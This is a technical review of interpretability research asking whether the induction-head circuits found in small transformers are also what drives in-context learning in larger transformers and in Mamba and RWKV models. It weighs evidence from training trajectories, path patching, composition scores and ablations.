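Models can behave alike but implement that behaviour differently. Loss curves, in-context learning scores and PCA paths all measure behaviour, whereas the claim that small-model circuits persist in large models is about implementation.

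### Larger models follow the path of smaller ones

The evidence for shared behaviour extends well beyond the models that Olsson and colleagues trained. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied checkpoints of OPT, a family of transformers from Meta, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest is about 13 times the size of Olsson and colleagues' largest model. Xia's team compared models at equal perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, instead of at equal amounts of training, so a small model late in training is matched with a large model at an earlier stage.

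"Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales" sorted about 102,000 tokens from books by whether a model's perplexity on each one had levelled off, was still falling, or was rising. The curves of each group's average perplexity against overall perplexity largely overlapped for different model sizes. Few-shot accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two worked examples in each prompt, also depended on perplexity and hardly at all on size.

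The match is incomplete, because the sorting rules captured only about 60% of the tokens and the rest followed no consistent trend across sizes. Group averages can also agree when the models differ on individual tokens. Xia and colleagues subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the 125-million-parameter model to generate texts that the small model favours over the large one. These texts were grammatical but implausible, and the models diverged clearly on them. Early in training the models got better at predicting the texts, but the larger ones later got worse while the smallest did not. Models with the same overall perplexity made different predictions on these texts.

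Xia and colleagues found no phase change in anything they measured. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because their first checkpoints for the three largest models come after about 8 billion tokens, later than either window given for the phase change in the 2022 paper. Their result for these models covers only the long stretch of training after it.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) covers the earlier part. It analyses 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For about 78,000 words in context, it compares the probability each checkpoint gave the word with the word's n-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the previous n − 1 words in the training data. With n = 1, this is the word's overall frequency.

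During training, the models' predictions fit progressively longer n-grams, from single words up to sequences of five. As the fit with longer n-grams improved, the fit with shorter ones got worse, especially in the larger models. Models of every size went through these phases in the same order, but larger models entered each phase sooner in the Pythia family and later in a family based on GPT-2.

### The same path without attention

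If this path depended on attention heads, models without them should take a different one. Michaelov and colleagues tested this by training a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same texts in the same order, with six random seeds for each. Neither Mamba nor RWKV has standard attention heads. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text token by token and stores information in a fixed-size memory called the state. RWKV is a recurrent network that also carries information forward in a running state.

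At every checkpoint from step 80 (about 42 million tokens) onwards, the models' log-probabilities for the test words correlated at 0.93 or higher, both between seeds and between architectures. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next token may be the main influence on the path, and perhaps the decisive one.

Early in training, three measures can account for a high correlation between two models. Word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explain between 86% and 98% of the variance in a model's log-probabilities at the point where frequency matters most. Suppose the same combination of the three explains 90% of the variance in each model, and the rest is unrelated. The correlation between the models is then √0.9 × √0.9 = 0.9. Later in training the combination explains less, so a correlation of 0.93 means that their log-probabilities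 also share variation it doesn't explain.

The test words are also a poor measure of in-context learning. Each comes from a single sentence with no capital letters after the first word, so names rarely recur and there is little to copy. For this transformer's batch and context size, the formula fitted by Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction starts at about 0.4 billion tokens, or roughly step 780. The correlation is at least 0.93 before and after that point. Mamba and RWKV may have learned induction at about the same time as the transformer, or the sentences may be too short to show that the transformer had learned it. The Mamba and RWKV models are also small, and their training stopped at about 2 billion tokens.

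Even so, the result makes a shared path much weaker evidence of a shared circuit. If models with such different parts develop alike on ordinary text, a small and a large transformer would probably develop alike whether or not they shared a circuit.

The same pattern appears in image classifiers, which are cheap enough to train by the thousand. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They included fully connected networks, several convolutional designs and a vision transformer, which uses attention. Checkpoints from these runs gave 151,407 sets of predictions. For each pair of checkpoints, with class probabilities p and q, they calculated

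distance = average over images of −ln(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + … )

The distance is zero when the predictions are identical. On an image with two possible classes, a model that assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10% is 0.11 away from one that assigns them 50% each.

They mapped the checkpoints with a variant of PCA that works from these distances. The predictions have 450,000 dimensions, but three accounted for 76% of the "stress", a measure of how well the map preserves the distances. A random walk also looks low-dimensional under PCA, but independent walks would each need their own dimensions. The networks' weights behaved like independent walks, with the leading dimensions capturing a proportionally smaller share of the variance as more random initialisations were added. The predictions of different networks, by contrast, shared the same few dimensions.

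A residual network (a type of convolutional network) with 43.9 million parameters followed nearly the same path as one with 0.3 million, but got further along it in the same number of updates. This is limited evidence that the two networks work alike, because fully connected and attention networks also stayed close to the same low-dimensional surface, although they process images quite differently.

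When Mao and colleagues compared whole paths at equal progress towards the correct labels, the convolutional networks still formed one group and the fully connected and attention networks another. Architecture affected the path more than the optimiser, the batch size or any other setting. All the designs had a median error of 1.5% or less on the training images, but on new images the median ranged from 9.6% for the large residual network to 39.7% for the fully connected networks. Similar paths on the training data therefore did not mean that the networks had learned the same thing.

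Mao and colleagues attribute the shared surface to the structure of the data and to a common starting point, since untrained networks give every class about the same probability. The networks then fit the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. Mao and colleagues could reproduce much of the map from four points: the uniform starting prediction, the correct labels, and the models' average predictions early and late in training. In language, word frequencies are easier to learn than longer patterns, so the order in which models learn them may also reflect the data more than the mechanism.

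### What nearly equal predictions leave open

A mathematical result helps to explain why a model's behaviour constrains its internals so loosely. In its last step, a language model computes the logit of each possible next token y as the dot product of f(x), a vector for the text so far, and g(y), a vector for the token. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, and their vectors span the whole space, their f vectors can differ only by an invertible linear map. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee that the f vectors are related in this way.

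Their proof constructs two models. In the first, each text's vector lies closest to the vector of the token the model predicts. The second has the same token vectors shuffled among the tokens, with the text vectors moved along with them. Both models make the same top predictions, but tokens that are neighbours in one may be far apart in the other. As the token vectors get longer, both models give nearly all the probability to the same answers and the difference between their predictions shrinks to zero, while the text vectors stay as different as before.

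Language models are rarely that certain, so the construction shows what is possible, not what usually happens. Still, Nielsen and colleagues found substantial internal differences between image classifiers that performed about equally well. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks were more alike, which slightly favours the idea that large models converge. But the positive theorem covers only the final vectors, and even two models with identical predictions could compute those vectors through different circuits in the layers below.

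### An induction circuit in Mamba

Despite the evidence from Mamba and RWKV, the shared path may still reflect something shared inside the models, because different parts can carry out the same algorithm. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for an induction circuit in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. In each Mamba layer, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it, and the state carries information over longer distances.

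They used path patching, which copies an activation from a run on an altered text into a run on the original and lets the effect spread only along chosen routes. If the logit of the right answer falls, the activation matters on those routes. They traced the circuit backwards from the prediction in three steps:

1. They replaced the state just before the second A, one layer at a time. Layer 17 had by far the largest effect, layer 20 had a weaker one, and most other layers hardly mattered.
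2. They replaced the inputs to the layer 17 state, one position at a time. Only the input at the token after B made much difference.
3. They replaced what the convolution received at that position. Changing either A or B had a significant effect on the prediction.

When the model reaches "sang" in "Vera Lind sang and Vera", the convolution therefore combines "Vera" and "Lind" and writes the pair into the state. When "Vera" appears again, the layer retrieves "Lind".

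| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Link B to the A before it | a previous-token head in an earlier layer | a convolution in the same layer as the lookup |
| Store the pair | at the position of B | in the state, one token after B |
| Retrieve B when A returns | an induction head attends back to B | the layer reads its state |

Wang and colleagues do not know why Mamba stores the pair one token late. They conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, but their comparison of the circuits is qualitative. They also used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into more interpretable features, and matched each feature in a Pythia transformer to the Mamba feature that was active on the most similar inputs. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained with different seeds. By this measure, changing the architecture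 made little more difference than changing the seed, even though the induction circuits have different parts. A comparison of features can therefore miss a difference in implementation too.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested the reply more directly. They trained small models to read 32 key-value pairs and then give the value for one of the keys. After changing that key in the text, they restored the original activations at one position at a time to find where each model had stored the pair. Restoring them at the value recovered the right answer in the attention model but not in Mamba, which at first suggested that Mamba did not use induction. Patching inside the layers then showed that in nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task, the convolution had moved the information to the following key, one token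 late, as in Wang's circuit.

Arora's team count this as induction because it has two stages, association and retrieval. Most of these Mamba models would not qualify under a stricter definition that requires the model to store the pair at the value. So whether two models share an algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. Barez and colleagues describe the principle that persists in larger transformers as using context to retrieve tokens when a sequence repeats, a description broad enough to cover Mamba too.

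In a further experiment, Arora and colleagues showed that one architecture can solve the same task well with either of two mechanisms. They designed a second retrieval task in which related tokens need not be next to each other. Mamba normally solved it in a single layer, but when they removed the convolutions, it learned a two-layer mechanism that stored the association at the value, as attention does. The widest model without convolutions still gave the right answer a probability of about 93%, though models with convolutions did better.

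### How far down the path evidence reaches

Transformers can implement induction in different ways, so the problem for Argument 6 is not limited to differences between transformers and Mamba. Small and large transformers may share an algorithm and have the same kinds of parts but still not share an implementation. The pointer variant in GPT-2, for instance, uses Q-composition. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes another variant in a small transformer that does statistical induction, where the second attention layer's queries and keys both come through the first MLP layer. All of the full-scale models in the 2022 paper have MLP layers, so they are not limited to the attention-only circuit.

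Models that perform alike may also use different algorithms. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) found that transformers, state-space models and hybrids with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters could all learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In the transformers and Mamba, much of this ability depended on function vectors, compact representations of the task that certain heads carry. Intervening on these vectors had little effect in Mamba2, a close relative of Mamba, and Wang, Tse and Zhu suspect that it uses another mechanism. Mamba2 also gained less from examples on some tasks, so it did not behave exactly like the other models.

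A shared path is direct evidence that the models behave alike on the texts tested, but at most weak evidence that they use the same algorithm. The evidence for a shared algorithm is stronger when the models also share a mistake typical of induction, such as predicting "Dursley" after "Mrs". A shared path cannot show how the models implement their predictions, because attention heads, convolutions and MLP layers can all contribute to the same prediction.

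Harder tests can distinguish some of these mechanisms by behaviour alone. On the task with 32 pairs, Arora and colleagues found that attention models were essentially perfect with 32 dimensions, while Mamba gave the right answer a probability of 74% with 32 dimensions and 90% with 256. An average over ordinary text can hide such a gap, because few sentences require a model to remember 32 arbitrary pairs.

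The 2022 comparison lacks a control model that is known to work differently. Michaelov and colleagues have released 73 checkpoints for each training run of their transformer, Mamba and RWKV models. The training sequences were 1,024 tokens long, so anyone can calculate the in-context learning score at the 500th token and put all three architectures on one PCA map. If Mamba and RWKV showed the same abrupt rise and the same turn, neither measurement could be evidence for attention heads in particular. They might not show both, since *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. If their paths clearly differed from the transformer's, while small and large transformers stayed close together on the same map, the resemblance between sizes would be much better evidence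 of a shared mechanism.

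## Checking for other query and key composition circuits

Induction is only one way two attention heads can work together. Larger models have more heads, and so more room for other circuits in which an earlier head's output changes the queries or keys of a later one. Olsson and colleagues consider the possibility of such circuits the most compelling alternative to their conclusion. If all these circuits form in the same window, induction heads could be a minor part of a large model's phase change, and circuits that small models lack could cause most of the rise in in-context learning.

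In that case, two of the three readings of "the same mechanism" could still be true. Large models could still contain induction heads, and previous-token heads could feed them. Only the strongest reading, that this circuit accounts for most in-context learning, would be wrong. The circuits could also plausibly form together, because circuits that share a part can't improve much until that part exists.

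### Attention scores as a sum over paths

In terms of the residual stream x, a head's score for attending from position i to an earlier position j is

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

In the first layer, x is just the token's embedding e, if one leaves out position and the rescaling that models apply before each layer. In the second layer, x also contains what the first-layer heads wrote. Let o_j stand for what one of those heads wrote at position j. Elhage and colleagues substitute e plus all the o's for x on both sides and multiply out, which gives four kinds of term:

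| Term | Source of the query | Source of the key | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_iᵀ W_QK e_j | the token itself | the token itself | no composition |
| e_iᵀ W_QK o_j | the token itself | an earlier head | K-composition |
| o_iᵀ W_QK e_j | an earlier head | the token itself | Q-composition |
| o_iᵀ W_QK o_j | an earlier head | an earlier head | both |

With 12 heads in the first layer, each second-layer head has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms. A third-layer head in an attention-only model has 169 paths for its query and 169 for its key, which makes 28,561 terms. Each term is a possible influence on where the head attends, and most may be close to zero.

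Heads can also combine through V-composition, in which a later head copies what an earlier head wrote. The two act like one extra head with its own attention pattern. For example, two heads that each look one token back can fetch information from two tokens back. V-composition changes what a head moves but not where it attends, so it can't produce the attention pattern of an induction head. Elhage and colleagues found that it had little effect in their two-layer model, though they expect it to matter more in larger ones. The rival explanation concerns Q- and K-composition.

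### Measuring composition between two heads

Whether two heads compose depends on whether the later one reads from the part of the stream that the earlier one writes to. Elhage and colleagues measure this from the weights alone:

K-composition score = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK, and V-composition replaces W_QK with the later head's W_OV.

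In the simplest case, an earlier head writes along a single direction u and a later head builds its keys from a single direction v. The formula then reduces to the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between u and v, which is 1 if the later head reads exactly what the earlier one writes and 0 if the two directions are at right angles.

Random matrices typically have a composition score of about 1/√d in a residual stream with d dimensions, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions and 0.014 for 5,120. Elhage and colleagues subtract the score expected from random matrices of the same shape, and any comparison between model sizes needs this correction. Even a corrected score shows only that one head could read another's output, not what the pair computes or whether it does anything useful on real text.

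*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a later version of Hoogland and colleagues' paper, tracks K-composition scores during the training of a two-layer model. In the later stages, the heads that became induction heads composed less with first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads. Computing these scores requires only saved weights, so one could repeat the measurement on a large model's checkpoints.

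The software error in the 2021 paper shows how a search for composition can miss everything except induction. To save time, the code reordered the matrices in each product, which is harmless when computing eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm. The faulty measure gave high values when an induction head built its queries from the same part of the stream that a previous-token head wrote to, and it filtered out other kinds of composition. A search for rival circuits needs a measure that does not favour induction.

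### Induction through the keys

The K-composition terms explain how an induction head finds its target. A perfect previous-token head writes W_OV e_(j−1) at position j, so its term in the later head's score is

e_iᵀ W_QK W_OV e_(j−1)

Each embedding is a column of the embedding matrix W_E. This term is therefore one entry of a large table with a row and a column for every vocabulary item:

W = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E

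Each row corresponds to the current token, and each column corresponds to the token before the candidate position. In "Vera Lind sang and Vera", the score from position 5 to position 2 is the entry for "Vera" and "Vera", and the score from position 5 to position 3 is the entry for "Vera" and "Lind". If the diagonal entries are larger than the rest, the head attends to the token that followed the current token last time.

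The table is too large to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of W is a combination of tokens that W maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. When the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the combination tend to match one another. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so one whose eigenvalues are almost all positive is unlikely to arise by chance.

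In their two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both in this matrix and in the one for copying. They had first noticed these heads because of their high K-composition, but a high composition score does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so the check is not circular and the result supports the account of the mechanism.

Positive eigenvalues still don't guarantee matching for every token. In a vocabulary of two tokens, take

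W = [−1, −4; 2, 5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, yet the first diagonal entry is −1, so the first token scores negatively against itself. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of matching on average.

### The eigenvalue-trace test

Olsson and colleagues turned this into a score that they could follow through training. For each head from the second layer onwards, they did the following:

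1. Measure how much each earlier head attends to the previous token on a sample text.
2. Compute the matrix W for each earlier head paired with the head under test.
3. Add these matrices together, weighting each by the result of step 1.
4. Take the trace of the sum, which is the total of its diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues.

A high trace means that the head attends more to positions where the preceding token equals the current one, using information from previous-token heads. In small attention-only models, the trace agrees with the prefix-matching score, which is good evidence that induction there works mainly through the keys. The 2022 paper plots the trace for the small models but not for the full-scale ones.

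The test detects only pure K-composition with previous-token heads. An earlier head that finds the subject of a sentence or the last open bracket gets almost no weight in step 3, however strongly later heads depend on it. The calculation also leaves out terms that alter the query and routes through MLP layers. The trace includes only diagonal entries, so matching "dog" with "chien" doesn't raise a head's score. A high trace in a large model would confirm that the small-model circuit is present there, but it wouldn't show how many other composed circuits formed at the same time.

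### Induction through the queries

A model can also make the same prediction by changing the query. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compare the two versions step by step. On the five-token example they work as follows:

| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | previous-token head | duplicate-token head |
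| Where it writes | position 2 | position 5 |
| What it writes | the token "Vera" | the position of the first "Vera", which is 1 |
| The induction head's query | the token "Vera" | position 1, shifted to 2 |
| The key it matches | the stored token "Vera" | the position code for 2 |
| What it copies | "Lind" | "Lind" |

The shift is simple if the model encodes positions as points on a circle. Let position n have the code (cos ωn, sin ωn). Rotating this code by the angle ω gives the code for n + 1, and W_QK can perform a rotation. The dot product with the code of position m is then

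cos(ω(n + 1 − m))

which is highest at m = n + 1. Using several values of ω makes the peak sharper.

This version needs position codes in the residual stream, because the earlier head has to copy one. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the stream. The models in the 2022 paper don't have position codes in the stream, and neither do models with rotary embeddings, a common method that brings in position only when a head compares queries with keys.

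The presence of duplicate-token heads doesn't by itself establish the pointer mechanism, because detecting repeated tokens is useful for more than induction. The same 2026 paper lists some of these heads in GPT-2 small, including two in the first layer, but it also finds them in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model that uses rotary embeddings.

GPT-2 seems to combine the two versions. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines K-composition between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads that feed GPT-2 small's induction heads by how strongly they compose, leaving out the first layer. The leading duplicate-token head had a median rank of 2, and the leading previous-token head a median rank of 4. The ranking pools queries, keys and values, so it doesn't show that the duplicate-token heads act through the queries.

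The spread of attention around the target is another hint. Li and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on a repeated list of random tokens and found that its induction heads also gave raised scores to positions near the earlier copy, especially those after it. Position codes would produce this spread because neighbouring positions have similar codes, whereas an exact match on token identity would not, since the neighbouring tokens are unrelated. But the pattern is only suggestive, because a K-composition circuit could also spread its attention if its earlier head attends to several recent tokens.

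Both versions would raise the prefix-matching score and the in-context learning score, but only the K-composition version would raise the trace. A large model could therefore pass every behavioural test for induction heads using a circuit that the small models in the 2022 paper cannot form.

### Other paths in the two-layer circuit

Composition beyond the minimal circuit matters even in small models. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) measured how much of two induction heads' effect the minimal account explains. Their two-layer attention-only model has eight heads per layer and keeps positional embeddings out of the residual stream. They fed the real text through the paths into these heads that are important under that account, and an unrelated text through all the other paths into them. They then compared the loss on each token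 with the original loss. On their scale, 100% means the loss did not change on any token, and 0% means the account did no better than treating the two heads as irrelevant.

| Paths that carried the real text | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Current token to query, previous-token head to key, attended token to value | 28.2% |
| The same tokens, also by way of other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Two further tokens of context for both the query and the key | 55.2% |
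| The attended token itself in one head's key | 73.5% |

The second row includes Q-composition. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and write a transformed copy of it, which the induction heads then use in their queries. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the query separately, adding these paths raised the share explained from 48.7% to 72.6%.

The last row concerns "parroting", which one of the two heads does in addition to induction. In parroting, the head attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whatever came before them. Removing this head would therefore also remove some in-context learning that doesn't depend on matching a prefix. If a head in a two-layer model mixes two functions, one can't assume that the whole effect of an induction head in a large model comes from induction.

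### How much room a large model has

A model with L layers of H heads has H² × L(L − 1)/2 pairs in which one head comes before the other. The layer and head counts in the 2022 paper give the following numbers:

| Model | Heads in total | Earlier-later pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 2 layers of 12 | 24 | 144 |
| Small, 6 layers of 12 | 72 | 2,160 |
| Full-scale, 4 layers of 8 | 32 | 384 |
| Full-scale, 10 layers of 20 | 200 | 18,000 |
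| Full-scale, 16 layers of 32 | 512 | 122,880 |
| Full-scale, 24 layers of 48 | 1,152 | 635,904 |
| Full-scale, 40 layers of 40 | 1,600 | 1,248,000 |

Each pair of heads could compose through queries, keys or values, so these counts apply to each type of composition separately. The number of heads grows 67-fold from the two-layer model to the largest one, and the number of pairs grows about 8,700-fold. The largest model also has about 632 million possible chains of three heads, while the two-layer model has none.

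These are possible pairs, not circuits in use. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their two-layer model were not involved in any substantial composition, though each could have been. The full-scale models also contain local heads, which limit what some pairs can do because they can attend only within a fixed distance. If one pair in a thousand passed some cutoff for composition, the largest model would have 1,248 such pairs of each type. No one could tell how many of these were circuits without knowing how often unrelated heads pass the cutoff.

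The count does show that the small models are a poor guide to which circuits a large one can form. A two-layer model has only 12 heads that can use the output of another head, so a new circuit has to be more useful than what those heads already do. Elhage and colleagues suggest that induction was the only use of composition that met this condition. Two layers are enough for other uses, however. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a two-layer attention-only model that solves a different task through composition.

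In that task, a sentence names two people and then repeats one of them. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small solves it with a larger circuit. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from "John", and name-mover heads copy the remaining name. In the rankings from *Every Component Is a Lookup*, the steering heads fed the name movers in every case traced, but through the keys in only 48% of cases, so the link often runs through queries or values.

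This circuit uses context to predict a name without repeating what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so it is the kind the rival explanation requires. But some of the heads that feed it are induction heads. Removing them would damage this circuit too, so it is unclear how much of the loss to attribute to induction. Induction heads and other composition circuits can overlap, so their contributions cannot always be added together.

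The 2022 paper has a more direct sign that circuits change with model size. Full-scale models with more than 16 layers have a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they attend to. Matching a prefix normally requires composition with an earlier head, so these heads probably belong to composed circuits that do something other than induction. Olsson and colleagues don't know what the heads are for and don't report whether they form during the phase change.

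### Why the usual measurements fit both explanations

Suppose a large model's in-context learning score rises by 0.3 nats in the window. Induction heads might supply 0.25 nats of this, or they might supply 0.05 and other circuits the rest. The score is the same in both cases, and so is the bump in the loss curve if the circuits improve predictions on a similar share of tokens. The PCA path turns whenever the losses start changing in a new direction, whichever circuits cause the change. Some prefix-matching scores also rise in both cases, since induction heads also form under the rival explanation.

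The equal scores of small and large models count somewhat against the rival explanation. If large models had many useful circuits besides the induction heads they share with small models, we might expect them to score higher. But the scores could be equal for other reasons. For example, other circuits in large models might take over predictions that induction heads make in small ones.

Dates for other types of head don't settle the question either. Xu recorded when each of three models first had at least 30 previous-token heads and 30 heads that attend to their own position. In Pythia 1B, both types reached that number at the same sampled checkpoint as induction heads. In OLMo 1B, induction heads reached it at 23 billion tokens, heads that attend to their own position at 52 billion, and previous-token heads at 117 billion. In OLMoE, all three had reached it by the first public checkpoint.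 So these types of head don't always become common at the same time, but the checkpoints are far apart, and attending to the current or previous position requires no composition. Nobody has dated a broad set of composed circuits in a large model.

### Measurements that could separate them

The losses on individual tokens allow an easy first check. One could sort the tokens of a text by whether copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token would predict them correctly, then compute how much of the rise comes from each group. If a large model gained much more than a small one on tokens where this literal induction fails, that would favour the rival explanation. Parroting and the name circuit also predict words that have already occurred, so the sorting has to depend on whether the pair of tokens repeats, not just the word. It would still put tokens predicted by "fuzzy"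 induction in the wrong group, with those that induction doesn't explain.

A stronger test would remove each head of a large model in turn, at closely spaced checkpoints across the window, and measure how much of the new in-context learning disappears. With 1,600 heads, ten checkpoints and the 10,000 texts of the 2022 paper, this would take roughly 2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, about a fifth of the compute needed to train a model with 13 billion parameters on 130 billion tokens. Using fewer texts would reduce the compute. The test would also need a new training run, because the existing checkpoints are too sparse.

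In their main results for small models, Olsson and colleagues recorded all attention patterns, then removed a head while keeping the later heads' patterns fixed. This removes what the head passes on through values but preserves its effect on later queries and keys. A previous-token head can therefore look almost useless under this test, even though the induction head depends on it. To find circuits that use query or key composition, one would also have to let the patterns change, or replace only what one head contributes to another's query or key. Because one head can compensate for the loss of another, one would have to remove groups of heads as well as single heads.

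The other approach is to change when one type of composition can form without affecting the others. Making the previous token directly available in the keys, as Olsson and colleagues did in small models, mainly helps induction. If induction heads account for most of the rise in a large model, this change should make nearly all of the rise come earlier. If they are one of several major contributors, only part of the rise should come earlier, and the rest should happen at the same point in training as before.

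One could also block Q-composition throughout training by computing every query from a copy of the residual stream without the attention heads' outputs. If a model with billions of parameters still showed the full rise at the usual time, the rise could not require circuits that depend on Q-composition. A smaller rise would be harder to interpret, because the induction heads that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied also use other heads' outputs in their queries. That result would favour the rival explanation only if the induction heads still formed and worked as well as before.

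## Testing by intervention and tracing circuits in larger models

When two things appear together in training, one may cause the other, or something else may cause both. To find out which, researchers have to change a model and see what happens. Olsson and colleagues did this in two ways, both on small models. Other teams have since changed the training data, removed attention heads from models with up to 7 billion parameters, and traced whole circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion.

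### Building the previous token into the keys

An induction head needs keys that carry information about the preceding token, and in a standard transformer an earlier layer has to supply it. Olsson and colleagues built this step into the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key just before it:

new key at j = σ(α) × k_j + (1 − σ(α)) × k_(j−1)

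Each head learns its own number α during training, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. The first token has nothing before it, so its key stays the same.

Attention scores are dot products, so mixing two keys mixes their scores in the same proportions. Suppose a text contains A B and later A again, and a head's query for A scores 10 against the key for A and 0 against any other key. If σ(α) is 0.1, the position of B scores 9 and the earlier A scores 1. After the softmax, B gets about 3,000 times as much attention as the earlier A, so one layer is enough for induction. A head that doesn't need the mixture can learn a σ(α) close to 1 and work like an ordinary head.

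If induction heads produce most in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models with smeared keys might go through it earlier than usual. Both happened. The one-layer model gained in-context learning, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. The two-layer model gained it earlier than its control. The main text reports the same result for "larger models", but the technical details list smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

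The smeared-key models and their controls had the same data and training schedule, so neither the data nor the schedule can explain the difference. The result also fits the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, in which supplying some parts of the circuit ready-made shortened or removed the plateau.

The experiment shows that letting a single layer match on the previous token is enough to increase in-context learning. It does not show that induction is the only mechanism in a deeper model, which has many more ways to use its context than a one-layer model does. Smeared keys can also help heads that don't do induction. For example, a head could find a surname by looking for whatever follows "Mrs", without matching the current token to anything.

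Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning. They rate the evidence for this claim as medium for small models and weak for large ones, and note that the mechanism could change later in training.

### Removing heads from small models

A full ablation sets a head's output to zero and lets everything after it change in response. In their main results, Olsson and colleagues instead used a pattern-preserving ablation, which keeps all attention patterns as they were before the removal. In an attention-only model, removing a head this way subtracts every path through that head from the logits, apart from a rescaling step. The only path that bypasses the heads depends on the current token alone, so all in-context learning in such a model must come from the heads. The method measures each head's contribution, excluding its effect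 on later attention patterns, and counts a path through two heads towards both.

For each ablation, the team calculated the change in the in-context learning score. They also took the dot product of the ablation's effect on per-token losses with the before-and-after vector, which is the change in those losses over the phase change, scaled to length one. In an invented example with three tokens, this vector is (−0.6, −0.8, 0), meaning that the first two tokens became easier to predict. If removing a head changes the losses by (+0.3, +0.4, 0), the dot product is −0.5, so the removal partly reverses the phase change. If removing another head changes them by (0, 0, +0.5), the dot product is zero, so that head helps the model, but not with anything learned during the phase change.

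In the small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For two-layer models, Olsson and colleagues also argue by elimination. The only other candidates they see are simple copying heads, which repeat earlier tokens without matching what came before them. One-layer models have these heads too, but their in-context learning never rises much.

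The results are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because in-context learning can also come from attention heads and MLP layers in combination. Removing a head may push an MLP layer's inputs outside their usual range and disrupt its output, even if the head did not contribute to in-context learning. Or an MLP layer may use two heads but need only one of them, so that removing either one appears to have no effect.

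Two of the small MLP models also gave odd results. In the four-layer model, ablation effects were much less sharply peaked than in any other model. In the six-layer model, removing one of the induction heads changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others. The team could not explain either result and calls the ablation evidence for MLP models only suggestive.

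The team ran no ablations on the full-scale models. They estimate that the compute required grows as N^1.33 for a model with N parameters, which assumes that the number of heads grows as N^0.33. In their full-scale series, however, the number of heads grows faster, rising 50-fold from 32 to 1,600 while N grows 1,000-fold. A full set of ablations would therefore take about 50,000 times as much compute for the largest model as for the smallest, rather than the 10,000 times their formula implies.

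### Changing the training data

Chen and colleagues made induction heads form faster or more slowly by duplicating or removing the training samples that influenced them most. They estimated the influence of each sample as

influence = −(gradient of the sample's loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the head's induction measure)

The induction measure is how much the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random text. Both gradients are with respect to the head's own weights only, and H describes the curvature of the loss around their current values. In the retraining runs, the team removed a sample by blocking its gradient while the heads were forming.

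In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads. However, Chen and colleagues compared the loss at token 500 with the average loss over the first 50 tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues compared it with the loss at token 50. Chen and colleagues' score therefore includes early gains that the original score leaves out, such as those from identifying the language of a text. The result supports a link between induction heads and the use of context in general, but it doesn't isolate the use of distant context, which improves during the phase change.

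A general change in model quality is an unlikely explanation, because in three models with added data, the overall loss on another set of Wikipedia text stayed close to the baseline. But the repetitive samples could have trained other mechanisms directly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible.

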